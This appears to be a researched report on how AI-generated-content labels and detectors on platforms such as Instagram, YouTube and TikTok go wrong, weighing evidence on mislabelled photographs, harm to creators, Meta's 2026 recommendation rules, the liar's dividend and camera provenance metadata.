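Altay and Gilardi, however, found no such spillover for headlines. Sanderson and colleagues found almost no overall change for unlabelled AI-generated images, which they attribute to two effects cancelling out. Labels on some synthetic images made the unlabelled ones seem more authentic, but also made participants more suspicious in general. The balance could easily differ between a survey with twelve posts and a feed that somebody scrolls through every day.

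Whether the effect does harm depends on which unlabelled pictures people believe more as a result. In the German experiment, belief in unlabelled real photographs rose significantly, by 0.024, while belief in unlabelled fakes rose by 0.011, which could be chance. Pawelczyk and colleagues caution that they had too few participants to establish that the two increases really differ. If they do, labels mostly helped people believe true things. In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, labels instead increased belief in false claims with human-made pictures. A real photograph with a false caption rightly has no AI label, and viewers seem to have taken the missing label as a sign that the caption was true.

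A real photograph wrongly labelled as AI would lose some of viewers' belief and also miss the gain that unlabelled photographs get. If a wrong label lowers belief by as much as a correct one did in the German study, about 0.09, and the unlabelled photographs around it gain about 0.02, the gap between them would be about 0.11. This is an extrapolation, since the German study mislabelled no news photographs, and the weak result for mislabelled photographs in the other survey suggests that the real gap is smaller. Still, a wrong label can do more harm as viewers come to rely on labels, even if the label itself stays the same.

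The same reliance on labels makes missing labels more dangerous. Instagram labelled only 15 of the 105 AI-made items in Indicator's audit, and viewers who assumed that Instagram labels AI content could have mistaken the other 90 for real.

### Do errors make people ignore labels?

Before their survey, Höltervennhoff and colleagues discussed labels with 18 people in five online focus groups. A few participants had not realised that a real picture could get an AI label. Half found missing labels more worrying than wrong ones, because an unlabelled fake can misinform or frighten people. Some thought a wrong label would be easier to recognise, since people may know about the event or find other pictures of it.

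This is reasonable for a football final but not for an event that only one person photographed. One focus group also worried that wrong labels on historical pictures could lead people to question the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the Holocaust. The evidence for both is overwhelming, but a viewer who sees a single labelled photograph in a feed doesn't see the rest of that evidence.

The larger survey produced a similar ranking. In the two groups with labels, 47.5% of participants considered both errors equally bad, 33.6% thought missing labels were worse, and 17.4% thought wrong labels on human-made images were worse. Most expected users who noticed either kind of error to lose trust in the labels, even if the error was rare. In the focus groups, some participants would tolerate an occasional mistake, while others wanted no errors at all.

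People seem to suspect that labels are sometimes wrong without being able to tell which ones. In the mislabelling group, 52.8% of participants had the impression that some human-made images had wrong labels, but so did 48.9% of the labelling group, where every label was correct. Four actual errors per person raised the share who suspected errors by only about 4 percentage points. The wording of the question may have encouraged suspicion, but it was the same for both groups.

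This would explain why people in the mislabelling group still relied on the labels, as Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude, although a third of them were wrong. The group averages don't rule out some loss of trust. If participants had begun to discount all labels a little, they would have believed more of the claims with AI-generated pictures, but leaving some of those pictures unlabelled has the same effect.

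The survey took about ten minutes, and participants did not learn which labels were wrong until it was over. On a real platform, people find out about errors when a photographer complains in public or a newspaper proves that its picture is genuine. They may then react strongly. In experiments on other kinds of algorithm by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing it make the same mistake. No experiment described here followed viewers through months of publicised labelling errors, so the idea that they would start to ignore AI labels is still a guess.

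Missing labels could undermine trust as much as wrong ones. A few people in the focus groups said they would lose confidence especially quickly if an obviously AI-generated picture had no label. Viewers can spot that error, but they may never notice that a plausible photograph has been wrongly labelled. A platform that labels cautiously to protect photographers could therefore lose its users' trust over the fakes it leaves unlabelled.

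For now, people still want labels. In the survey, 75.7% of those who had seen them wanted them on real platforms, and 13.5% did not. Even unreliable labels can be useful to a viewer who knows how unreliable they are. In the earlier example with NewsGuard's average false positive rate, 74% of the labels were wrong, but a labelled picture still had a 26% chance of being AI-made, compared with 5% for an upload picked at random. Taking such a label as proof that the picture is fake would be a much bigger mistake than ignoring it completely.

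## What does a wrong label cost the person who posted the picture?

A viewer who believes a wrong label may think less of the person who posted the picture, even if the viewer's beliefs about the event don't change. Instagram and Facebook can now also stop recommending a post because of a mistaken detection, and contesting the mistake takes time and effort.

### Trust in people who use AI

The largest body of evidence on reputation comes from the workplace. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, hiring managers, legal analysts and investors. In every experiment, participants trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less if the professor graded with AI, investors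 trusted a firm 18% less if its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less.

Trust fell even when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed the result. It also fell among participants who often used AI themselves. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann attribute the drop to people still expecting human effort in creative and intellectual work, which makes work done with AI seem less legitimate.

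A photographer whose picture is wrongly labeled did not use AI, or used it only to remove a speck. Viewers don't know this, so they could well react at first like Schilke and Reimann's participants. Their reaction could be even worse, because participants' trust fell furthest when somebody else exposed the AI use, for instance with an AI detector. If a platform adds an AI label to a picture that the photographer presented as a photograph, the photographer appears to have been caught using AI.

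The percentages probably don't apply to labels on posted pictures. The experiments made participants aware of the AI use, whereas people scrolling through a feed may overlook a small label. Most of those people also aren't considering hiring the photographer or investing in the business. The graphic designer's clients are the closest comparison, since they were judging someone they might pay for visual work. Neither account of the experiments covers anyone who was falsely accused, so it is unclear how much trust a photographer would regain by proving the label wrong.

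### Embarrassment and backlash

In October 2026, Brendan Keefe, an investigative reporter at the Atlanta television station WANF, posted an old picture with his recollections of covering the Enron scandal 25 years earlier. *That Pesky AI Label* (2026), from FTVLive, a site about the television news business, reports that he had apparently used AI to make the picture clearer and that a "Made with AI" tag appeared under it. Keefe quickly deleted the post and put up the blurry original. FTVLive summed up the story as "Caught ya!"

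The label was arguably correct, because a model that sharpens a blurry picture has to add detail that the camera didn't record. That matters more in a reporter's picture than in most. But if Keefe only enhanced a real picture, "Made with AI" overstated what the model did. YouTube's *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*, a help page that predates the platform's May 2026 changes, lists sharpening, upscaling and repair as minor edits, so under that page he would not have had to disclose a similar edit to a video. The mockery was about being caught using AI, and FTVLive did not suggest that the picture misrepresented anything.

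Artists have met the same reaction. LeeYouk interviewed two creators before building the trial system. One described a backlash against another artist who had used AI to calibrate the colours of an animation, and felt that a general AI label had overshadowed everything the artist had done by hand. The other, who worked on an Instagram magazine linked to a Korean broadcaster, used generative fill to fit pictures to the page layout. This creator considered the edits too minor to disclose, and worried that viewers who saw an AI label would assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past it.

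Creative Bloq, an art and design site, quotes a Reddit user whose simple drawing Instagram labelled as AI. The user said they had added a written watermark in Photoshop without using AI, and feared that the label "could hurt my page if people believe it".

Like the photographers' complaints of 2024, these accounts describe annoyance, worry and some public ridicule. None establishes that anyone lost a client or income because of a wrong label. Such losses would be hard to document, since a client who sees the label and hires someone else has no reason to tell the photographer.

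### Do viewers scroll past?

Experiments provide only limited evidence that viewers will ignore labelled posts. Tubefilter's *TikTok’s AI labels might not be effective* (2026) quotes two studies from 2025. One found that labels "did not significantly change" how users engaged with posts. The other found that labels that only identified the content as AI-generated had "little impact" on how likely participants said they were to engage.

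LeeYouk describes similar results, but they may come from the same two studies, so they shouldn't be counted twice. It cites research by Wittenberg and colleagues in which a plain AI label hardly changed people's intention to engage, while labels warning that a post could mislead were better at discouraging them from sharing misinformation. It also cites a study by Gamage and colleagues, which found that the presence of labels did not significantly change reported engagement. However, in the two experiments with 11,044 participants described earlier, labels on AI-generated images made people less willing to share political news posts.

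These studies largely measured what participants said they would do, and saying that you would share a post has no consequences. They could also have missed small effects. A 3% drop in engagement would be hard to detect in a survey of a few hundred people but could matter to someone who earns a living from a large account.

News organisations may lose trust and subscriptions as well as likes. One study that LeeYouk cites found that detailed disclosures of AI use in news made readers more likely to check sources but lowered their trust and reduced subscriptions, even though participants had said they preferred the detail. Li and Lu, also cited there, found that generated news images reduced trust in the organisation compared with photographs. A newspaper whose real photograph gets an AI label could suffer a similar loss if readers notice the label and believe it.

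### What changed on 2 December 2026

Even if a label puts off no viewers, it can reduce a post's audience if the platform recommends the post to fewer people. An earlier version of Meta's help page required labels on realistic AI video and audio, including songs with AI-generated vocals, and warned of possible penalties for leaving them out, but Meta stated there that it "does not require a label for images". A photographer whose real picture was mistakenly labelled as AI had therefore not broken a labelling rule, even in Meta's view.

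Instagram had begun to tie reach to labels before December, starting with accounts that feature an AI-generated person. MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* reports that when Instagram launched its "AI creator" label in May, it said the label would not affect how it distributed an account's posts. Instagram later told accounts with an AI persona to add an "AI-generated profile" label or become "non-recommendable", which also affects what they can earn. People who used AI tools but appeared as themselves did not need the label.

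The rules of 2 December cover ordinary accounts and, unlike the old help page, images. As Harrison Dupré reports, they work as follows:

- Creators must label realistic AI-generated images, video and audio.
- If Meta detects such content without a label, it limits the content's reach and notifies the creator.
- The creator can regain eligibility for recommendations by declaring that AI made the content or by requesting a review.
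- Accounts that consistently post unlabelled AI content lose recommendations to new accounts.
- Obviously unreal content and minimally edited images do not need a label.

Meta describes the penalty as a limit on recommendations, so existing followers can presumably still see a penalized post. If so, a photographer with many followers would lose less than a newcomer who relies on strangers discovering their work.

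The exemption for minimal edits should protect the beach photograph with the missing speck, but only if Meta's systems recognise that the edit was minimal. The visible labels that gen-ai.news reported in September 2026 on pictures edited in Canva suggest that they may not always do so. If the same faults persist, a wrong label could now also stop a picture from being recommended.

The rule on repeat cases makes errors more serious for people who post often. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of real photographs at random. Someone who posts 200 photographs a year would expect two false flags, with an 87% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87). Real errors are unlikely to be random. A photographer who always uses the same noise-reduction program may be flagged repeatedly and look exactly like someone who consistently posts undeclared AI pictures. How serious the consequences are depends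 largely on whether Meta disregards flags it later withdraws, and on how many flags count as "consistently".

For musicians, too, the cost of a mistake can come through recommendations, since Deezer leaves out tracks that its detector classifies as AI-generated.

### Why a photographer might accept a false label

A creator whom Meta has flagged by mistake may well do better to declare falsely that AI made the picture than to wait for a review, at least if they care mainly about reach.

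Suppose a photograph would have received 10,000 views from recommendations, with the daily number halving each day, and Meta limits it as soon as it goes up. Assume also that Instagram doesn't make up for lost time once it lifts the limit:

| What the photographer does | Views from recommendations |
|---|---|
| Declares at once that AI made it, and the label deters nobody | 10,000 |
| Declares at once that AI made it, and the label deters 10% of viewers | 9,000 |
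| Wins a review after two hours | about 9,400 |
| Wins a review after two days | 2,500 |
| Wins a review after four days | 625 |

With a two-day review, waiting would be the better choice only if the label deterred more than 75% of viewers. The engagement studies suggest that it deters far fewer. The figures also apply only if the photographer wins. With a 60% chance of success, the two-day review would yield an average of only 1,500 views. A review within hours could make honesty worthwhile, but even that may be too slow for a picture of breaking news.

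The calculation leaves out reputation, which could reverse the answer for some people. A hobbyist may not mind a label on a sunset picture, but a news photographer who declares that AI made a real photograph makes a false statement about their own evidence, and would later have to explain it to an editor. Schilke and Reimann's results suggest that admitting to AI use damages trust less than being exposed by someone else, but this photographer did not use AI.

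Meta could weaken the incentive by continuing to recommend a post until the review is over. But people who post fakes would then request reviews too, and their posts could spread in the meantime. Limiting this privilege for accounts that repeatedly lose reviews would reduce the abuse, though this would again depend on accurate reviews.

Photographers can also try to avoid detection by deleting the metadata before they upload. The Fstoppers opinion piece *Instagram's Optional AI Labels Are Worse Than No Labels at All* describes a "cottage industry" of tools and tutorials for deleting Content Credentials. Deleting metadata would not stop a classifier or a watermark detector. It could also remove a signed record that the picture came from a camera, which the photographer might need in a dispute.

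### Contesting a label

Platforms differ a good deal in how much control they give the person who posted the picture. The table combines the newer rules from Meta and YouTube with a comparison of the platforms' documentation by Blotato, a company that sells social media tools.

| Platform | Can the creator get a label removed? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram and Facebook | Yes, if Meta agrees | Request a review |
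| YouTube | Yes, with some exceptions | Change the disclosure in YouTube Studio |
| Pinterest | Yes, if Pinterest agrees | Appeal through customer support |
| TikTok | No, not after posting | None documented for labels |

YouTube's procedure is the easiest for an honest creator, who can correct a mistaken automatic label without waiting for a decision. The label by itself doesn't affect recommendations or eligibility to earn money. People who post fakes can abuse the same setting, but this may do little extra harm, because the automatic label applies only when the creator hasn't specified whether they used AI, and a determined liar could have answered "no" at the start. YouTube can also penalise creators who consistently fail to disclose AI use, including by removing their content or suspending them from the programme that pays them.

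Under the exceptions, a real video could still get a permanent label if editing software wrongly adds C2PA metadata marking it as fully generative. The creator would probably have to export the video again with correct metadata and upload it as a new post.

On TikTok, a creator who can't change the label might also have to delete the video, losing its views and comments, and start again, as Keefe did with his picture. TikTok offers appeals when it removes content or accounts, but labeling a video doesn't remove it. Blotato had found no published way to remove or appeal a label on Instagram, although Creative Bloq reported that users could turn it off. The review Meta announced in December is therefore an improvement for creators who didn't know where to complain.

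Harrison Dupré mentions no deadline for Meta's reviews and no list of the evidence Meta will accept. She reports that Meta employees had recently described the company's push towards automated moderation as a "mess", which Meta disputed. If an automated system also handles the reviews, it might repeat the original error, particularly if it looks only at the uploaded file.

A reviewer would need evidence that the detector didn't have. A photographer could offer the original camera file and the frames taken just before and after, and an illustrator could offer a layered file. But someone who photographed on film decades ago may have only a negative, and someone who saved over the original may have nothing. This evidence wouldn't settle a dispute over whether an edit was "minimal", because both sides may agree on what the photographer did. Settling that dispute takes a published rule with examples,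 like the list on YouTube's help page.

### Why reversals would undercount the errors

Meta's published figures on how often people saw and tapped "AI info" don't include the number of successful appeals, which would give a minimum count of the labels Meta itself considers wrong.

Even a complete count of successful appeals could be far below the number of errors. Suppose Meta wrongly flags 1,000 real photographs, and 700 photographers declare that AI made the picture, 200 do nothing, and 100 request a review. If 80 of those 100 win, Meta would record 80 mistakes, or 8% of the true number. The 700 false declarations would look like confirmation that the detector was right. If Meta used them to train or calibrate its next detector, that detector would learn to flag more photographs like these.

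Meta could get a better estimate by choosing flagged posts at random, restoring their reach while it checked them, and asking the creators for their original files. Photographers would then have no reason to lie about their pictures to get their audience back.

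## Do wrong labels help people deny real evidence?

Someone shown doing wrong in a real photograph may welcome an incorrect AI label on it. Before platforms had such labels, Chesney and Citron (2019) argued more broadly in *Deep Fakes* that deepfakes help liars escape responsibility for things that really happened, an advantage they called the liar's dividend. A politician recorded taking a bribe can say that AI made the recording, and the excuse is more plausible once people know that convincing fakes exist.

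This argument doesn't depend on labels. A separate claim is that a false denial becomes more believable when a wrong label or detector result seems to confirm it. That would take four steps:

1. Real evidence of something damaging appears.
2. A detector or a platform marks it as AI-made.
3. The accused, or people on their side, cite the result.
4. Audiences discount the evidence more than they would have if they had heard only the denial.

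Detectors flag some real pictures as AI-generated, and people post the results as proof of fakery. There is much less evidence on how audiences react, because nobody seems to have measured how much more convincing a wrong flag makes a denial.

### How much a flag could add

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as a problem of inference. A voter has to judge whether a political recording is genuine, and the dividend is the probability the voter assigns to a genuine recording being fake.

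Suppose 100 of 1,000 political recordings are fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine recordings:

| What the voter knows | Genuine recordings | Fake recordings | Probability that the recording is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has checked it | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| The detector passed it | 855 | 10 | 1.2% |
| The detector flagged it | 45 | 90 | 67% |

The published model covers recordings that pass the detector, but the same calculation applies to those it flags. A politician in one of the 45 wrongly flagged recordings can deny it far more believably than a politician in one of the 855 that passed, at least to voters who trust the detector and have no other evidence.

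The calculation assumes that somebody runs one detector and reports the result. A politician's supporters could instead try several and publish only the result they like. In NewsGuard's audit, five tools flagged an average of 13.3% of the 15 authentic war images, but ScamAI alone flagged 6. Anyone who tried all five tools would therefore have found a flag for at least 40% of the images. A flag chosen this way is weak evidence, but someone who sees only a screenshot of it can't tell how many other tools didn't flag the image.

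### Experiments on false denials

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians gain by calling true stories fake. They ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched real incidents in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, made an insensitive or embarrassing remark.

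Some participants then read an invented response in which the politician called the story false or the video a deepfake. In one version, the politician appealed to uncertainty about what is true, and in another, they blamed political opponents. In four of the experiments, the comparison group saw no response. Participants then rated whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

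| Politician's response | Change in support after a written report | After a video, February 2021 | After a video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals to uncertainty | +0.17 standard deviations | No significant change | No significant change |
| Blames opponents | +0.21 standard deviations | No significant change | +0.14 standard deviations |

When a politician denies a written report, the gain in support is substantial for a single statement. In the first experiment, about 44% of participants who read a report with no response from the politician said they would not support him or her. Either denial reduced this to between 32% and 34%. Even supporters of the opposing party became somewhat less hostile.

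Video was much harder to deny. The one successful denial came just after the 2022 midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger. By then, the share of people who had never heard of deepfakes had also fallen from 22% to 8%. Both samples predate today's video generators, so the result for video may be out of date.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found in early 2024 that falsely calling a video a deepfake clearly helped politicians more than apologizing. They showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, and asked them to imagine seeing it online with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an invented apology or an invented statement that the clip was a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership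 ability at about 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.0 among those who read the apology, and were more inclined to think the clip had been manipulated.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result. Schiff and colleagues compared denying a video with staying silent, whereas Grohmann and colleagues compared it with apologizing. A politician who apologizes accepts that the clip is genuine, so the apology may have lowered the ratings as much as the deepfake claim protected them. The German participants also had little reason to know the politicians or care about their parties.

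In both studies, participants saw only the politician's denial, with no label or detector result to support it. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have added either. Höltervennhoff and colleagues put wrong labels on real pictures, but nobody in their mock posts was denying an accusation. An experiment to test whether wrong labels help people deny real evidence would show all participants the same incriminating video and denial, and show half of them a wrong AI label too.

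Existing results allow guesses in either direction about what such an experiment would find. In one of the experiments by Schiff and colleagues, a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim eliminated the gain from making it, though that gain was small (0.08 standard deviations). A wrong label would instead support the lie while appearing neutral. The invented fact-checks in Hameleers and Marquart's Dutch study worked roughly like this, and they made a real video less credible.

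However, disbelief in the evidence may explain only part of a denial's effect. Grohmann and colleagues estimated that about a sixth of the gain in leadership ratings, 0.20 of 1.22 points, came through the belief that somebody had manipulated the clip. Each extra point of that belief, on a seven-point scale, went with a leadership rating only 0.22 points higher. If a wrong label works mainly by making people think the clip is fake, it might do little to improve the politician's standing. These figures rest partly on correlations, though. A court or an election authority would also care more about whether people believed the clip than about how they rated the politician.

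### A photograph and a screenshot

The best-known case of a detector error being used to deny real evidence dates from October 2023, in the first days of the war between Israel and Hamas. The Israeli government posted a photograph that it said showed the burnt body of a baby killed in Hamas's attack. 404 Media's *AI Images Detectors Are Being Used to Discredit the Real Horrors* reports that the idea that it was AI-generated spread after the American commentator Ben Shapiro reposted it. Jackson Hinkle, an anti-Israel influencer with more than half a million followers, then published a screenshot in which the detector AI or Not classified the photograph as AI-generated. According to DW's *Fact check*, he presented the screenshot as proof.

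The screenshot accurately showed the tool's result, which 404 Media reproduced. But four other detectors disagreed, and AI or Not classified the other two photographs in the Israeli post as real. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, found that the disputed image had consistent shadows and clean straight lines, which image generators of the time usually got wrong. The company later changed its verdict to "inconclusive" and blamed compression and alterations that hid identifying details.

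Farid could not tell what the photograph showed or when it was taken. Its authenticity therefore doesn't prove Israel's description of it, let alone the separate claim that Hamas had beheaded 40 babies, which the White House had retreated from. People could reasonably argue about what the photograph proved, but those who accepted the screenshot had no reason to consider that question.

One post with the screenshot had more than 21 million views before it disappeared, according to The New York Times' *A.I. Muddies Israel-Hamas War in Unexpected Way* (2023). That number measures how widely the false result spread, but not how many people believed it or would have trusted the photograph otherwise. Some viewers probably distrusted anything the Israeli government posted.

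Hinkle cited the flag to attack Israel's evidence, not to defend himself against an accusation. No accused person in the cases described here cited a wrong detector result in their own defence, though it would be easy to do. Google's detector flagged five politicians' images that Full Fact considered apparently real. If one of those images had shown something embarrassing, the politician could have cited Google's own tool as evidence that it was fake.

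A wrong notice on the platform itself might be more persuasive than a screenshot, because people see it alongside the evidence. Poynter (2023) describes an example from the same month, in which a Community Note on X, a user-written fact-check shown with a post, wrongly called a graphic image from the war AI-generated. The note later disappeared, but people who had already read it would have had to return to the post to find out.

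### Invented detector results

People can cast doubt on a real photograph even when no detector has mislabelled it. On 1 March 2026, the photojournalist Erfan Kouchari photographed the aftermath of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran for a state-affiliated Iranian outlet. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) describes how an X user soon posted coloured "heatmaps" of the pictures with outputs from Gemini and ChatGPT, and called the photographs "very likely all AI-generated images". Real forensic heatmaps highlight irregular parts of an image. Two specialists who looked at these heatmaps doubted that they were genuine, and one believed that AI had made them.

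A second photographer had recorded the same scene seconds later from another position, and international news organisations had published Kouchari's pictures. Kouchari also posted his original and edited versions side by side. The edited version was heavily processed but showed the same three people in the same positions. He wrote that he didn't expect the comparison to convince his accusers. The post received 615 likes before he deleted it.

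Eight days after the strike, an account called the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute challenged a New York Times photograph of crowds in Tehran. It published an error level analysis, a technique for finding differences in how parts of an image respond to compression. But it had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the buttons and text around the picture, and screenshots add their own compression patterns. The newspaper replied that the analysis misrepresented ordinary compression. The thread was already spreading by then and eventually received more than 600,000 views, and anlen and Alimardani report that the correction reached far fewer people.

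A more accurate detector would not have prevented either episode, because the errors came from apparently fabricated graphics and a misused technique. It might even make such fabrications more convincing, because people would have more reason to trust what looked like its results. But anlen and Alimardani think the heatmaps persuaded people by confirming what they already suspected about state-affiliated media. If so, many of those people might have rejected the photographs without a heatmap, just because someone said they were fake.

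### Denials without any tool

In September 2025, a video appeared to show someone dropping a black bag and a long white object from a White House window. According to AM 920 The Answer's *Trump says video showing items thrown from White House is AI*, the White House seemed to confirm the video, telling news outlets that it showed a contractor doing maintenance. Hours later, President Trump told reporters that the video had "got to be fake" because the windows were heavy and sealed. He blamed AI, then added, "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI." Smith (2025), in *Trump says the video of garbage bags*, notes the irony of the remark.

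Trump's stated reason was about the windows, and no label or detector was involved. The stakes were low, and the official explanation had already made his denial hard to believe. Still, the denial is a clear example of someone calling apparently real footage AI-generated without technical evidence.

People also dismiss real evidence as AI-generated when the stakes are much higher. On 28 February 2026, American strikes hit a school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes how some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called a photograph of the children's graves AI-generated. Later checks confirmed that it was authentic. According to the paper, the accusers used no detector and relied only on a well-founded distrust of the Iranian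 state.

A month earlier, people had disputed evidence against that state. Global Voices' *Iran's internet blackout as media event* (2026) reports that people called videos of the killing of protesters "fake", "old" or AI-generated, although independent checks confirmed the videos. Once the killings became undeniable, they blamed foreign agents instead. People who switch excuses so easily probably don't depend much on any detector.

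Such denials did not begin with AI. Schiff and colleagues mention a Spanish foreign minister who in 2017 dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos", and an American mayor who called recordings of his offensive remarks "phony, engineered tapes". In their experiment on written reports, politicians who called a report misinformation gained only slightly more support than those who flatly denied it, and the difference (0.06 standard deviations) could have been due to chance.

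This is a good argument against blaming labels for the whole liar's dividend. It is less convincing for video, where denials often failed in the experiments. A liar whom nobody believes has more to gain from a wrong label than one who already persuades people with a bare denial. If wrong labels matter, the effect should be easiest to find with clear footage and an audience that doesn't already distrust whoever published it.

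### Making real evidence look artificial

Someone might also create the misleading signal on purpose. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), calls such attempts "reversal" attacks. The attacker tampers with a file or the signals attached to it so that authentic media appears synthetic or synthetic media appears authentic. The signal may even be technically accurate, like a label that reports a trivial AI edit without indicating how small the edit was.

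The report's hypothetical examples show that the way a result is displayed can determine whether the attack works. A viewer who learns only that AI generated or modified a picture can't tell whether the change mattered. Showing a thumbnail of the original and the area that changed would often let the viewer judge this at a glance. The same display would help photographers who had removed a speck of dust. Microsoft has an interest in recommending this display because it helped found C2PA, the standard the display relies on, but the reasoning holds for any system that keeps the same information.

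Young and colleagues also recommend that public checking tools show only high-confidence results and leave weaker signals to forensic investigators. People would then have fewer screenshots of doubtful results to circulate. But ordinary users would miss some correct warnings, and the many commercial detectors that already give a percentage for any picture could continue to do so.

A cruder method is to make a fake and use it to discredit real pictures. According to Alimardani and Rigot, in April 2024 somebody used AI to add a third leg to an injured man in a photograph from Gaza's Al Shifa Hospital. People then circulated the altered picture as evidence that images of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. The researcher Tal Hagin found the original, but the altered version continued to spread.

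An AI label on the three-legged version would have been correct but could still have helped people who wanted to discredit the original, so preventing false positives would not solve this problem. Linking the altered picture to the original would help more, because viewers could see that the man and his injuries were real.

### Can provenance defeat a false denial?

A trustworthy record of a recording's origin could counter a denial before anyone runs a detector. In the model from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the liar's dividend on signed recordings falls to zero once most authentic recordings carry a signature. But the dividend on unsigned recordings rises, because a missing signature becomes a reason for suspicion.

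In the earlier example with 1,000 recordings, suppose that 90% of the 900 genuine ones have a valid signature and none of the fakes do. That leaves 90 genuine recordings among 190 unsigned ones:

| What the voter knows about an unsigned recording | Probability that it is fake if nobody signs | Probability that it is fake if 90% of genuine recordings are signed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has checked it | 10% | 53% |
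| The detector passed it | 1.2% | 10% |
| The detector flagged it | 67% | 95% |

A wrong flag on an unsigned recording would then be almost impossible to overcome without other evidence. In the model, this is a penalty for not signing, which is fair to a television company that could easily sign its footage but much less fair to a witness who can't. During the Iranian crackdown of January 2026, guards at checkpoints searched phones and detained people who had protest footage. Some witnesses photographed only the blood on the pavement, because raising the phone higher might have given them away.

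Alimardani and Rigot nevertheless want cameras and editing software to record provenance by default, and platforms to preserve it. They also recommend apps such as ProofMode and Tella, which let witnesses control the identifying data attached to a recording. Young and colleagues recognise the same difficulty and call for research into displays that don't discredit authentic media just because it has no provenance record.

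The zero in the model also assumes that voters accept the signature. Someone who believes a government fabricates evidence may believe it fabricates signatures too. Kouchari's accusers could already have looked at a second photographer's pictures of the same scene, and they could have dismissed a signature as well.

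## Can a label keep up when editing tools generate pixels?

A signature can show that nobody has tampered with a picture's edit history, but somebody still has to decide which edits deserve an AI label. That decision was fairly easy when generating pixels meant typing a prompt into an image generator, but phones and editing programs now generate pixels when people zoom in, remove a lens flare or enlarge a small picture.

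### What cameras and editors generate

Google's Pixel 11 Pro, which went on sale in August 2026, can zoom to 120x. Boone and Rathi (2026), in *The Pixel 11 series*, credit this to a new chip and Google's latest imaging models. According to PetaPixel's *Google Pixel 11 Pro Review* (2026), generative AI adds detail to a very poor crop, and the result is good enough for social media. The phone doesn't add generated detail to people, and it turns text that is too small to read into nonsense shapes.

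The telephoto camera magnifies 5x and has 48 megapixels, so to reach 120x, the phone has to crop to 1/24 of the frame's width and height. That leaves 1/576 of the sensor, or about 83,000 pixels. If the phone saves the result as a 12-megapixel picture, it has to fill about 144 pixels for each one the sensor recorded. Merging several frames can recover some real detail, but most of the fine texture has to come from the model.

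Digital cameras calculated pixel values before editing tools began generating them. Each point on an ordinary camera sensor records only red, green or blue, and software estimates the other two colours from neighbouring points, so two thirds of the colour values in a normal digital photograph are estimates. This software works from what the sensor measured nearby, whereas a generative model adds detail based on what fur or brickwork usually looks like.

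Some changes have moved away from generation. Google dropped Reimagine, a one-button tool for generating new imagery, and Pixel owners now have to use Gemini for that. The camera app still has tools for erasing and moving objects.

The metadata depends as much on the product as on the edit. In the table below, the Google entries come from IPTC and 9to5Google (2024). The Samsung entries come from PetaPixel's *Samsung’s Image Authenticity Approach is Backward and It’s AI’s Fault* (2025) and Android Authority. The Photoshop entries come from *AI Tool Guidelines* (2025), a list by CAPA, a Canadian photography association.

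| Product and tool | What it adds to the picture or file |
|---|---|
| Pixel 10: ordinary photograph | C2PA record with the source type "computational capture" |
| Google Photos: Magic Eraser, Magic Editor, Zoom Enhance | Source type "Edited using Generative AI" |
| Pixel: Best Take, Add Me | Source type "Composite of captured elements" |
| Galaxy S25: ordinary photograph | No C2PA record |
| Galaxy S25: AI flare removal | C2PA record and a visible mark, "AI-generated content" |
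| Photoshop: Generative Fill, Generative Expand, Generative Upscale | Content Credentials |
| Photoshop: Denoise, Spot Healing Brush, Sky Replacement | No Content Credentials |

A Samsung phone's AI label can overstate a small edit before the picture reaches any platform. When PetaPixel removed the flare from a photograph of a tree, the phone marked the picture as AI-generated. The C2PA record is more informative, listing the device, the time of the edits and the AI tools used, according to SamMobile (2025). But viewers see the mark first, and a screenshot would keep the mark without the record. A Samsung support page updated in January 2026 still describes an AI watermark in the bottom-left corner.

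Add Me has the opposite problem. It combines pictures taken in quick succession so that the person holding the phone can appear in the group photograph. Google classes the feature as non-generative, so the file gets no AI source type, even though the whole group was never in front of the camera at once.

It is unclear which source type suits the 120x zoom. Boone and Rathi don't mention metadata, but *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) explains that the Pixel's camera app attaches a description suited to each capture mode. "Computational capture" would be wrong, because IPTC limits it to non-generative processing. "Edited using Generative AI" would describe the pixels accurately, but a photographer who had only zoomed in might sincerely deny having edited anything.

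### One photograph, four rules

Take a 12-megapixel photograph of forty people protesting outside a town hall. Someone could brighten it, remove a speck of dust with a generative tool, run it through an AI upscaler that invents texture in the brick wall, or use AI to add the mayor to the edge of the crowd. A platform could decide which of these edits to label in at least four ways:

| Edit | Share of pixels AI generated | Label any AI use | Label if AI generated over 1% | Label if the edit changes what the picture shows | Label if the edit would mislead viewers |
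|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightening | 0% | No | No | No | No |
| Removed speck | 0.013% | Yes | No | No | No |
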